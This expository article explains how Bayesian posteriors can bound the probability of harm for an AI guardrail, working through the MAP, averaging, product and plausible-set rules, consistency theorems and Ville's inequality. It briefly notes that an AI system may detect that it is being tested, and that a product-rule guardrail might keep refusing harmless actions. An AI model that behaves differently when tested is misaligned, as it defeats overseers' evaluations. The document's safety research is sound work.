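# Safety guarantees for decisions based on a Bayesian posterior when observations are not independent and identically distributed

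## Hypotheses, posteriors and four ways to judge an action

A Bayesian decision maker assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about how the world works, updates those probabilities as observations come in, and uses them to choose actions. Here, a hypothesis is a complete probability model that specifies the probability of every possible sequence of observations and the probability that each action under consideration does harm. The true hypothesis is the one that generates the observations, and the decision maker does not know which one it is.

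A safety guarantee in this setting is a mathematical statement that the decision maker's estimate of harm will never, or only rarely, fall below the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. Whether such a statement can be proved depends on how the decision maker combines many weighted hypotheses into a single estimate. It also depends on the data, especially on whether one observation affects the next.

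### From prior to posterior

The weights on the hypotheses before any observations are the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis h is the probability P(D | h) that h gives to the data D actually observed. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the weights after the observations:

P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′)

The denominator sums over all the hypotheses and only makes the weights add up to one, so the ranking of the hypotheses depends only on prior times likelihood. The formula is just arithmetic, and using it to update beliefs requires a further principle, conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that this principle requires a rational person who learns D to adopt P(h | D) as the new probability of h.

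Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the data. The guarantees in their standard form therefore all assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the set and has positive prior weight. They must be modified when no hypothesis in the set is true.

### Independent and dependent observations

In the simplest case, observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution regardless of the others. Rolls of one die are i.i.d., even if the die is loaded, but daily weather is not.

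Suppose a forecaster weighs two hypotheses about rain in Tel Aviv. Under the independence hypothesis, each day is wet with probability 0.385, regardless of the day before. Under the persistence hypothesis, a wet day follows a dry day with probability 0.25 and follows a wet day with probability 0.6. The persistence probabilities come from *Markov chains*, a set of Lancaster University course notes. Both hypotheses imply a long-run share of wet days of about 0.385, so a forecaster with a long record can distinguish them by the order of the wet and dry days but not by the share of wet days.

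If a dry day is followed by three wet days and then three dry ones, the independence hypothesis gives the last six days a probability of 0.385³ × 0.615³, or about 0.013. The persistence hypothesis gives them 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.020. If the forecaster began with equal weights, the persistence hypothesis now has a posterior of about 0.60. If those six days had instead alternated, starting with a wet one, their probability would have been the same under the independence hypothesis but (0.25 × 0.4)³ = 0.001 under the persistence hypothesis, whose posterior would have been about 0.07.

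In general, if a hypothesis treats the data as i.i.d., its likelihood is a plain product with one factor per observation, and shuffling the data changes nothing. If it allows dependence, each factor is the probability of an observation given all the earlier ones:

P(z₁, …, zₜ | h) = P(z₁ | h) · P(z₂ | z₁, h) · … · P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, h)

Wet and dry days tend to come in runs. *The weather generation game* (Wilks and Wilby, 1999), a review of statistical weather models, traces this finding to Quetelet, who reported it for Brussels in 1852. The review also gives a formula for the variance of the number of wet days in a long stretch under a persistence model. With the Tel Aviv numbers, this variance is about twice what it would be if the days were independent. A forecaster who wrongly treats the days as i.i.d. therefore counts a month of records as roughly twice as much evidence about the climate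 as it is.

Dec ​isions can also make observations dependent. For example, if a doctor changes the treatment after seeing how the last patient fared, the next observation depends on the previous one.

### Harm and the guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contains the four rules below and most of the theorems about them. It treats harm as a yes-or-no event, with H = 1 if harm occurs and H = 0 if it does not. Each hypothesis gives a probability that H = 1 for a given action in given circumstances. One way to compute this is to multiply the probability, under the hypothesis, of each state that might follow the action by the probability that the state counts as harmful, and add up the results. The data need not include records of past harm, because a hypothesis can also give a probability of harm using a separate specification of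 which states are bad.

This leaves open what harm is. The paper does not require anyone to write down a safety rule in advance, but it does require some process that produces information about harm. It leaves building that process to future work.

A guardrail checks each proposed action at the moment of decision and refuses it if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues for using guardrails on AI systems because tests before release are only spot checks. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed test is much weaker evidence of safety, since conditions in use may differ from those in the test and a system may detect that it is being tested.

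Refusing can do harm too, as when a doctor withholds a drug from a patient who needs it. For this reason, a later design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) withholds an answer if the predicted harm of releasing it exceeds the predicted harm of abstaining by too much. The simpler guardrail with a fixed threshold is enough to show how the rules differ.

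### What the most probable hypothesis is good for

The obvious way to use a posterior is to act as if the most probable hypothesis were true. Statisticians call this choice MAP, for maximum a posteriori. It is optimal when the task is to name the true hypothesis and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for any wrong answer (0-1 loss). The expected loss of naming h is then the probability that h is false, 1 − P(h | D), which is smallest for the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

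A weakness of MAP is that it assumes all errors cost the same. The textbook chapter *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of sensors that watch a forest for fire, where missing a fire is worse than a false alarm. The remedy is to multiply the probability of each error by its cost and choose the option with the lower expected cost. In the chapter's numerical example, a surveillance system gives a posterior probability of 0.05 that an intruder is present, and missing an intruder costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, in units of one false alarm, while sounding the alarm has an expected cost of 0.95. The system should therefore stay silent, as it would under MAP.

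That agreement depends on the cost ratio of ten. If a missed intruder cost twenty times as much as a false alarm, silence would have an expected cost of 1.0 and the alarm would be the better choice. The break-even ratio is 19. MAP gives the same answer above and below that ratio because it doesn't use the costs.

Judging an action also differs from naming a hypothesis because the guardrail must estimate a number, the probability of harm. A wrong hypothesis may give nearly the right number or a wildly wrong one, but 0-1 loss penalises both equally. Under squared error, where the loss is the square of the difference between the estimate and the truth, the best estimate is the posterior mean, as Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* shows. For the probability of harm, this means averaging the estimates from all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. But squared error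 penalises an estimate that is 0.1 too high as much as one that is 0.1 too low, and for safety the low estimate is usually the worse mistake.

### Four rules and one action

Four rules for turning a posterior into an estimate of harm recur throughout the subject.

The most-probable-hypothesis rule, or MAP, takes the harm probability from the hypothesis with the highest posterior.

The posterior-average rule multiplies each hypothesis's harm probability by its posterior weight and adds up the products.

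The product rule computes the same products but does not add them. It finds the hypothesis with the largest product and takes that hypothesis's harm probability as the estimate. The posterior weight helps to select the hypothesis, but the estimate is not reduced if that hypothesis is improbable.

The plausible-set rule takes the highest harm probability among hypotheses that pass a cut-off α, a number above 0 and at most 1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior, highest first, and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The top hypothesis always stays, since its share is 1. The shares shrink down the ranking, so once one hypothesis fails, all those below it fail too. A low α makes the rule cautious because it keeps a large set of hypotheses. At α = 1, ties aside, only the top hypothesis is left and the rule is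 the same as MAP.

Suppose a doctor is considering a drug for a patient and has three hypotheses about how the patient will respond. Hypothesis A has a posterior probability of 0.6, and under it the drug has a 0.01 probability of causing harm. Hypothesis B has a posterior probability of 0.3 and a harm probability of 0.05. Under hypothesis C, the patient has a rare sensitivity to the drug. It has a posterior probability of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.8. The doctor refuses any treatment whose estimated harm probability is above 0.1.

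| Rule | Estimate of harm | Verdict at 0.1 | Estimate is too low if the truth is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis (MAP) | 0.01 | allow | B or C |
| Posterior average | 0.101 | refuse | C |
| Product rule | 0.8 | refuse | none of the three |
| Plausible set, α = 0.2 | 0.05 | allow | C |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 0.8 | refuse | none of the three |

MAP allows the drug because it uses only hypothesis A. B and C have a combined posterior probability of 0.4, but the estimate would still be 0.01 even if harm were certain under both.

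The posterior average is 0.006 + 0.015 + 0.08 = 0.101, just above the threshold of 0.1, so the doctor refuses. Nearly four fifths of the average comes from hypothesis C, the least probable of the three. Moving one percentage point of posterior from C to A would lower the average to about 0.093, which the doctor would accept. A threshold of 0.1 is equivalent to assuming that the drug brings a sure benefit worth 1 and that harm is a loss of 10. The expected loss from harm is then 1.01, slightly more than the benefit, so refusing is right by the same calculation as in the intruder case.

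The product rule rejects the action more clearly. Its three products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.08, so it selects hypothesis C and returns C's harm probability of 0.8, which is eight times the average. The estimate can also jump. If C's posterior fell below about 0.019 while B's stayed the same, B would have the largest product and the estimate would drop from 0.8 to 0.05.

The estimate from the plausible set depends mainly on whether the set includes hypothesis C. The shares are 1 for A, 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33 for B, and 0.1/1.0 = 0.1 for C. At α = 0.2 the set contains A and B, and the estimate is the higher of their harm probabilities, 0.05. At α = 0.05 the set also contains C, and the estimate rises to 0.8. No value of α gives an estimate between 0.05 and 0.8, and when α is above a third the set contains only A. The posterior does not determine α. The theorem for dependent data provides a way to choose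 it, based on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and the risk of failure that the decision maker will tolerate.

The product rule and the low cut-off are not necessarily the best choices. If hypothesis A is true, both reject a drug that harms one patient in a hundred, and they overstate the danger by a factor of eighty. A rule that never understates harm can still be useless, for example if it always gives 1.

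### The committee and the question of a bound

Bengio and colleagues illustrate their goal with a committee of wise people who hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data so far. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member states how likely it is to cause harm.

Averaging their answers gives each member an equal vote. This works well if most members agree with the one who is right. Suppose nine members say 0.01 and the tenth, who has the correct theory, says 0.8. The true probability of harm is then 0.8, but the average is 0.089, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 allows the action. A simple way to rule this out is to use the highest probability any member states. As long as one member is right, the true probability cannot exceed it.

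This argument needs no statistics, only the premise that the true theory is among the hypotheses. But a large set of hypotheses will nearly always include one that predicts disaster. There is likely to be one on which even a glass of water is probably lethal, so a guardrail that treated every hypothesis equally would refuse everything. The guardrail therefore has to consider how plausible each hypothesis is, which the posterior measures. The product rule and the plausible-set rule both rely on the most pessimistic hypothesis while ignoring those that the evidence has made too implausible.

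Ignoring any hypothesis risks ignoring the true one. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless derive upper bounds on the unknown true probability of harm that can, in principle, be computed from the posterior. The final version of their paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. For i.i.d. data, the product rule gives such a bound once there are enough observations. For dependent data, the plausible-set rule gives one from the start, but the bound may fail with a small probability δ. A smaller δ requires a lower α, which means a larger set of hypotheses and usually a looser bound.

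Both results concern harm under the true hypothesis, which is a demanding standard. In 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead defined safety relative to the posterior, that is, to what one could reasonably anticipate from the available information. Their definition excludes harms that come from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. By this standard, the right figure for the doctor's drug is the posterior average, 0.101, even if the patient has the rare sensitivity. The estimate does not have to match the true probability of harm, so it is not a problem if it falls below it. Under the 2024 standard, such an underestimate is still a problem, and it can be addressed only by assuming that the true hypothesis had some prior weight.

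## Why the most probable hypothesis becomes the true one with i.i.d. data

Suppose a coin is fair, and we compare that hypothesis with a rival under which the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A tail has probability 0.5 under the true hypothesis and 0.4 under the rival, so each tail multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by 1.25. Each head multiplies them by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by about 1.04. A fair coin gives heads and tails about equally often, so the odds grow exponentially, by roughly 4 per cent every two tosses.

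The same thing happens with any i.i.d. data and any single false hypothesis. Logarithms make it easier to follow because they turn the multiplications into additions. Write h* for the true hypothesis, h for a rival and Dₜ for the first t observations. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(h* | Dₜ) / P(h | Dₜ)] = log [P(h*) / P(h)] + Σ log [P(zᵢ | h*) / P(zᵢ | h)]

The prior sets the starting point of these log odds, and each observation zᵢ adds one step. With i.i.d. data the steps are independent of each other and have the same mean. That mean is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data from h* count against h:

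KL(h*, h) = Σ P(z | h*) · log [P(z | h*) / P(z | h)]

The sum runs over all the values z that one observation can take. The divergence is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1. If x = P(z | h) / P(z | h*), the average of x − 1 under the true hypothesis is at most zero, so the average of log x, which is minus the divergence, is also at most zero. The divergence is zero only if h and h* give the same distribution. Otherwise, each observation moves the log odds towards the true hypothesis on average.

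For the coin, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 nats per toss, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Starting from even odds, the expected log odds reach 2.996, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, after 2.996/0.0204, or about 147 tosses. If the gambler had started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the fair coin, it would take about 338 more tosses. An unfavorable prior adds a fixed delay, whereas a rival hypothesis closer to the truth reduces the expected gain in log odds from every toss. Against a rival with heads probability 0.51, reaching 20 to 1 from even odds takes about 15,000 tosses.

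These figures are averages, and the individual steps are noisy. After 147 tosses the log odds have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the false hypothesis is still ahead about one time in eight. The mean grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number, so after 1,000 tosses the false hypothesis is ahead less than one time in a thousand. By the law of large numbers, the average step approaches the divergence, so the log odds in favour of the truth grow without limit.

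### From one rival to infinitely many

This argument deals with one rival at a time, so it covers any finite number of them. It isn't enough for infinitely many rivals, because even if each one eventually becomes less probable than the true hypothesis, there might always be some rival that is still more probable.

Proposition 3.1 of Bengio and colleagues closes the gap for a countable set of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. It assumes that the observations are i.i.d. draws from h*, that no two hypotheses give the observations the same distribution, and that h* has positive prior weight. Then, with probability 1:

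(a) the posterior probability of h* converges to 1, and that of every other hypothesis to 0;

(b) there is a number N such that h* is the most probable hypothesis at every time t ≥ N.

The proof rests on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. The theorem assumes that a hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior and that the data are generated from that hypothesis. Under mild conditions, the posterior then converges with probability 1 to the hypothesis that was drawn. Doob only outlined the argument, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) fills in the details.

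Before each observation, the expected value of the next posterior probability of a hypothesis h equals the current one, because a Bayesian who expected to become more confident of h would already be more confident of it. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Here, the limit is the probability of h given the whole infinite sequence of observations. An infinite i.i.d. sequence determines the distribution behind it, since the long-run frequency of each outcome equals its probability. If no two hypotheses share a distribution, the sequence also determines which hypothesis is true, so the limit is 1 if h is true and 0 if it is false.

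Doob's theorem is about a hypothesis drawn from the prior, so it allows the posterior to fail on a set of hypotheses with a total prior weight of zero. A decision maker facing one fixed truth needs the posterior to converge for that truth. Suppose h* has prior weight 0.001 and the posterior fails to converge with probability 0.1 when h* is true. The probability of drawing h* and the posterior then failing would be 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, but Doob's theorem requires it to be zero. The same contradiction arises for any positive prior weight and any positive probability of failure. In a countable set, "almost every hypothesis" therefore means "every hypothesis with positive prior weight", which proves (a).

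Part (b) follows from (a). The posterior of h* eventually rises above one half and stays there. The posteriors of all other hypotheses then sum to less than one half, so none of them can be more probable than h*.

### The harm bound

Proposition 3.3 of Bengio and colleagues is that from time N onwards the product rule's estimate is never below the true probability of harm. For a proposed action, write w(h) for the current posterior weight of h, f(h) for the harm probability under h, and h′ for the hypothesis that the rule picks. The proof takes four lines:

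1. After time N no hypothesis outweighs the truth, so w(h*) ≥ w(h′).
2. Multiplying both sides by f(h′) gives w(h*) · f(h′) ≥ w(h′) · f(h′).
3. The rule picked h′ because its product is the largest, so w(h′) · f(h′) ≥ w(h*) · f(h*).
4. Together, lines 2 and 3 give w(h*) · f(h′) ≥ w(h*) · f(h*). Dividing by w(h*), which is positive, leaves f(h′) ≥ f(h*).

This argument doesn't require f to be a probability. Lemma 3.2 in the same paper covers any bounded, non-negative f, such as the expected cost of an accident. N comes from Proposition 3.1, which doesn't involve actions, so the same N works for every action. This matters for a guardrail that has to check many proposals.

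The bound does not by itself favour the product rule over MAP, because after time N the most probable hypothesis is the true one and MAP gives exactly the true probability of harm. Unlike MAP, the product rule also limits how far harm can be underestimated before N. Line 3 holds at all times, and dividing it by w(h′) shows that the product rule's estimate is at least the true harm probability times w(h*)/w(h′). If h′ is ten times as probable as h*, for example, the estimate is at least a tenth of the true harm probability.

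The posterior average, by contrast, can stay below the true harm probability forever, although the gap shrinks to zero. For example, if the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.99 and assigns harm a probability of 0.8, and every other hypothesis predicts no harm, the average is 0.792.

The product rule also becomes less overcautious as data accumulate, but only for actions that carry some risk. If the true harm probability is 0.01, the rule is certain to pick the true hypothesis once that hypothesis has a posterior above about 0.9901, because the rivals then have too little weight left to produce a larger product. For a perfectly harmless action, the true hypothesis has a product of zero. Any rival that assigns harm a nonzero probability then has a larger product, even if its posterior is one in a billion, so the rule uses a rival's harm probability instead. A guardrail built on the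 product rule could therefore keep blocking a harmless action however much data it had.

### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

Proposition 3.1 requires the hypotheses to make different predictions about the observations. Two hypotheses can agree on every observation and still disagree about harm, particularly when the data contain no record of harm. The divergence between their predictions for the observations is then zero, so their relative odds remain equal to the prior odds.

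Suppose the true hypothesis gives an action a harm probability of 0.2, and a second hypothesis that predicts exactly the same observations gives it 0.1. If the second hypothesis has three times the prior weight of the true one, its posterior approaches 0.75 and the true hypothesis's approaches 0.25. The products of posterior and harm probability then approach 0.075 for the second hypothesis and 0.05 for the true one. The product rule therefore selects the second hypothesis and gives half the true harm probability, and more data of the same kind will never correct this error. So i.i.d. data protect a decision maker only if the observations can distinguish between hypotheses that differ in ways that matter for harm.

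The condition of positive prior weight is just as necessary. Without it, the posterior may never settle at all.

### Why the set has to be countable

Many ordinary models have uncountably many hypotheses. If a coin's probability of heads can be any value between 0 and 1 and the prior is uniform, each exact value, including the true one, has a prior probability of zero. Statisticians then use a weaker requirement called posterior consistency, which means that the posterior concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of the truth as data accumulate. A rule that needs the most probable hypothesis can use the value with the highest posterior density, which is the posterior probability per unit of length.

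The harm bound fails even where the posterior is consistent. Suppose harm occurs exactly when the coin lands heads, so the probability of harm equals the probability of heads. After s heads in n tosses, the value that maximises posterior density times harm probability is (s + 1)/(n + 1). If the coin is fair and n = 100, this estimate is below the true value of 0.5 whenever there are 49 heads or fewer, which happens with probability 0.46. The errors get smaller as n grows, but they keep recurring. Proposition 3.3 holds for countable sets because the posterior can single out the true hypothesis exactly, which it cannot do with any amount of data when a continuum of hypotheses surrounds the true one.

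The Bernstein-von Mises theorem gives the size of the remaining errors. In a smooth model with finitely many parameters, and a prior density that is smooth and positive around the truth, the posterior after many observations is close to a normal distribution. Its variance is 1/(t · I), where t is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes neighbouring parameter values. A fair coin has I = 4, so the posterior standard deviation is about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. If the harm probability varies smoothly with the parameter, a decision maker can add a margin of a few standard deviations, but some probability of error remains at each check.

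Consistency can also fail. Doob's theorem covers uncountable sets, but the exceptional set, where consistency can fail, can be large even though its prior weight is zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme case of an agent whose prior puts all its weight on the parameter value 0. This agent never learns any other value, but the theorem still holds because all the other values together have zero prior weight. Miller replies that this objection applies only to badly chosen priors. In a model with finitely many parameters, a prior density that is positive everywhere confines the failures to a set of zero volume. He concedes that the theorem cannot be used to determine whether consistency fails at a given parameter value.

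Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example in which the exceptional value is easy to find. A parameter θ lies between 1 and 2, with 1 included and 2 excluded. If θ = 1, the observations are uniform between 0 and 1. For any other θ, they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ. The true value is θ = 1, and the prior is uniform. All the observations are below 1, so among the other values of θ the likelihood grows as θ approaches 2, where the predicted distribution is almost the true one. The exact value θ = 1 fits better still, but it has no prior weight, so the estimate converges to 2. The posterior's predicted distribution approaches the true one even though its estimate of θ is wrong. If an action had a harm probability of 0.8 at θ = 1 and 0.01 everywhere else, the decision maker would become ever more confident of 0.01. Schwartz points out that the estimates become consistent if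 the prior gives θ = 1 any positive weight, which is the condition in Proposition 3.1.

### Failures in flexible models

The failures can be much worse than a single exceptional value when the observations can take infinitely many values and the model allows every distribution over them. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman proved that with finitely many possible values, such as the faces of an ordinary die, the posterior is consistent at every distribution whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior weight. But for any die whose true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many faces, and for any false distribution, he constructed a prior that puts positive weight on every neighbourhood of the truth and still leads the posterior to converge to the false distribution. The gambler has seen only finitely many faces at any time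 but must draw conclusions about all of them, so strong enough prior assumptions about the unseen faces can outweigh the data.

In 1965 Freedman showed that inconsistency of the posterior is typical in a topological sense. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that the pairs of a prior and a true distribution for which the posterior is consistent form a set of the "first category", the topological counterpart of a set of measure zero. This does not contradict Doob, who measured the exceptional set by the decision maker's own prior, but it means that whether the posterior is consistent in "almost every" case depends heavily on how size is measured.

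Freedman had built the 1963 priors to make the posterior fail, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesian statisticians objected that nobody would ever use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman responded with priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one example, the goal is to estimate a location, such as the true position of an object, from measurements with symmetric errors of unknown distribution. The location has a normal prior. The error distribution has a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, centred here on the bell-shaped but heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayes estimate does not approach the true location of 0, although the ordinary mean or median of the measurements would. With a large sample, the Bayes estimate lies near a value γ about half the time and near −γ the other half. It behaves almost as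 if the errors followed the Cauchy curve, which fits these data better when centred away from 0.

Schwartz's 1965 paper also gives the standard remedy. For every ε > 0, the prior must put positive weight on the hypotheses within Kullback-Leibler divergence ε of the truth. Freedman's priors cannot satisfy this condition, although they put weight on all neighbourhoods in a looser sense. If the condition holds, the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that give nearly the right probabilities. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) sets out the proof by comparing the numerator and denominator of Bayes' formula, both taken relative to the likelihood of the truth. The numerator, which is the total weight of clearly wrong hypotheses, shrinks exponentially. The denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential because it includes the hypotheses close to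 the truth. When the set of hypotheses is countable and the truth has positive prior weight, Schwartz's condition holds because the truth has divergence zero from itself.

How much a decision maker should worry about these failures depends on the model. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, argue that inconsistency is implausible in sensibly parametrised models with finitely many parameters. Inconsistency would require the model to contain densities that oscillate ever faster around the true one, and a modeller could hardly include these without knowing the truth beforehand. Flexible models with infinitely many parameters routinely contain such densities, so their consistency has to be proved case by case.

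### When the guarantee begins

Even when the hypothesis set is countable and all the conditions hold, Proposition 3.3 gives no upper bound on N, which is finite with probability 1 but depends on the particular sequence of observations. The decision maker also can't tell when N has been reached. The smallest N that works comes just after a rival hypothesis leads for the last time, so identifying it would require knowledge of the future. A high posterior for the leading hypothesis doesn't show that N has been reached, since a false hypothesis can also have a high posterior for a while.

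With more assumptions, we can say something about N. In the coin example, let A = √(0.5 × 0.6) + √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.9949. Choi and Ramamoorthi call this quantity the affinity of the two distributions. It equals 1 if they are identical and is smaller the more they differ. Starting from even odds, the probability that the false hypothesis is tied or ahead after t tosses is at most Aᵗ. Adding up these probabilities for toss t and every later toss gives at most Aᵗ/(1 − A), which falls below 0.01 at about 1,950 tosses. So with probability at least 0.99, the true hypothesis stays ahead from then on. The gambler can do this calculation without knowing which coin is the true one, because the affinity is the same either way.

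An infinite set of hypotheses generally rules out such a calculation, because it may contain rivals whose affinity to the truth is arbitrarily close to 1. *New Approaches to Bayesian Consistency* (Walker, 2004) gives a partial substitute for countable sets. If Schwartz's condition holds and the square roots of the prior weights have a finite sum, the total posterior of all hypotheses beyond any fixed distance from the truth shrinks exponentially. Prior weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the square-root condition, but weights proportional to 1/k² do not. The result doesn't cover rivals within that distance, and one of them could still have the highest posterior and predict less harm than the true hypothesis does.

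A weaker bound holds from the very first observation. Line 3 of the proof did not use N. Dividing it by w(h*) instead of comparing weights gives

f(h*) ≤ max over h of [w(h) · f(h)] / w(h*)

The true probability of harm is at most the largest product divided by the true hypothesis's current posterior. In the drug example, hypothesis C had a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.8, which gave the largest product, 0.08. If C is true, the bound is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, which equals the true value. If an unlucky run of data lowers C's posterior to 0.018 and leaves B's unchanged, the product rule switches to B and gives a harm probability of only 0.05. The bound is then 0.015/0.018, or about 0.83, which is still above the true value of 0.8. If C's posterior fell to 0.01, the bound would be 1.5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

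This inequality does not require i.i.d. data or distinct hypotheses. However, the decision maker cannot compute its right-hand side, because w(h*) is the posterior of the true hypothesis, and they do not know which hypothesis that is. To use the inequality, they need a lower bound on w(h*) that holds whichever hypothesis is true. Such a bound exists even when the observations depend on the past.

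## What the posterior still guarantees when observations depend on the past

For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues define a hypothesis as a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations. An i.i.d. hypothesis is the special case in which each observation has the same distribution regardless of earlier ones. The set of hypotheses is still countable, and the true hypothesis must still have positive prior weight. Two hypotheses may now be identical, because the results for dependent data do not require hypotheses to be distinguishable by their observations.

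### Where the i.i.d. argument fails

With i.i.d. data, the log odds of the truth against a rival grow without limit because each observation adds the same amount on average, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With dependent data, the divergence can vary with the past, shrink towards zero or be zero after some point. If the divergences have a finite sum, the log odds can settle at a value that favours the rival.

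Choi and Ramamoorthi give an example in which the observations are independent but their distribution changes. Suppose a doctor gives a series of doses and measures a response to each, equal to β times the dose plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. If the squares of the doses have a finite sum, the data never determine β. For example, let the doses be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and suppose the true β is 1 and a rival hypothesis says it is 0. A dose x adds x²/2 nats on average to the log odds in favor of the true value, so the infinite series adds only 2/3. Starting from even odds, the final log odds have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.15, so the posterior ends up favoring the rival with probability 0.28.

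A better method of inference wouldn't help here. Choi and Ramamoorthi show that the posterior converges to the truth for almost every hypothesis under the prior exactly when those hypotheses can be assigned non-overlapping sets of infinite sequences, each with probability 1 under its own hypothesis. With i.i.d. data, the long-run frequencies of the outcomes define such sets. With the shrinking doses, any set of sequences that has probability 1 under one value of β has probability 1 under every other value, so even an infinite record would leave β uncertain.

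### The inverse posterior of the truth

Even without convergence, we can study how far the posterior probability of the true hypothesis h* can fall by tracking its inverse, Wₜ = 1/P(h* | Dₜ). Bengio and colleagues show in Lemma 4.1 that Wₜ is a supermartingale when the data come from h*, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value.

In the proof, w(h) is the current posterior weight of h, and m(z) = Σ w(h) · P(z | Dₜ, h) is the probability of the next observation z averaged over all hypotheses.

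1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of the truth after observing z is w(h*) · P(z | Dₜ, h*) / m(z).
2. Its inverse is therefore Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ · m(z) / P(z | Dₜ, h*).
3. To get the expected value under the truth, multiply by P(z | Dₜ, h*) and add up over all z that are possible under the truth. The factor P(z | Dₜ, h*) cancels, which leaves Wₜ · Σ m(z).
4. Since m is a probability distribution, Σ m(z) is at most 1, and the expected value is at most Wₜ.

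The sum in line 4 is below 1 only if some rival with positive weight assigns positive probability to observations that have probability zero under the truth. Otherwise the expected value equals Wₜ, and the inverse posterior is a martingale.

The fair coin and the alternative with heads probability 0.6 illustrate this. When the two are equally probable, the inverse posterior of the fair coin is 2. A head lowers the posterior to 0.5/1.1, or about 0.455, and raises the inverse to 2.2. A tail raises the posterior to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and lowers the inverse to 1.8. If the coin is fair, the expected inverse after the toss is still exactly 2, while the expected posterior rises slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.505.

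The proof of Lemma 4.1 does not assume independence, because P(z | Dₜ, h) can depend on the entire past. It averages over observations drawn from the true hypothesis h*, whereas the martingale argument behind Doob's theorem averages over the decision maker's own predictions.

### Ville's inequality and the floor

A quantity that doesn't rise in expectation can still rise by luck. Ville's inequality limits how often a supermartingale can do this if it is never negative. For such a supermartingale M with starting value M₀ and any number c above 1,

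P(Mₜ ≥ c · M₀ at some time t) ≤ 1/c

Bengio and colleagues explain the inequality by treating Wₜ as the price of a stock. Suppose an investor buys a share at the price W₀ and plans to sell when the price reaches 20 times W₀, or at a fixed deadline if it hasn't by then. The price never rises in expectation, so no such plan can bring in more than W₀ on average. If the price reached the target with a probability above 1/20, the sales at the target alone would bring in more than W₀ on average. Sales at the deadline could not offset this, because the price is never negative. The probability is therefore at most 1/20 for every deadline, and so also without a deadline. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on the analysis of rare events, gives the formal version of this proof.

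For any single time chosen in advance, the bound of 1/c follows from Markov's inequality. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) describes Ville's inequality, from his 1939 doctoral thesis, as the extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once. This extension matters to anyone who checks the data repeatedly. A conventional test has a 5 per cent error rate only if the researcher fixes the sample size beforehand. Someone who keeps sampling until the result is significant will get false positives far more often. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. A guardrail that consults the posterior before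 every action checks the data even more often.

Proposition 4.2 of Bengio and colleagues applies Ville's inequality to the inverse posterior. Its starting value W₀ is 1/P(h*), and it reaches 1/δ times that value exactly when the posterior falls to δ times the prior. So, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ under the true hypothesis,

P(h* | Dₜ) ≥ δ · P(h*) at all times t

If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.1, for example, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.005. Requiring 99 per cent instead lowers this floor to 0.001. The floor depends only on the true hypothesis's prior weight and the chosen probability, not on how many rivals there are, how closely they resemble the truth or how long the observations continue. If the decision maker can assume that the prior weight is at least some small number, the floor supplies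 the missing lower bound on w(h*) that the harm bounds for dependent data require.

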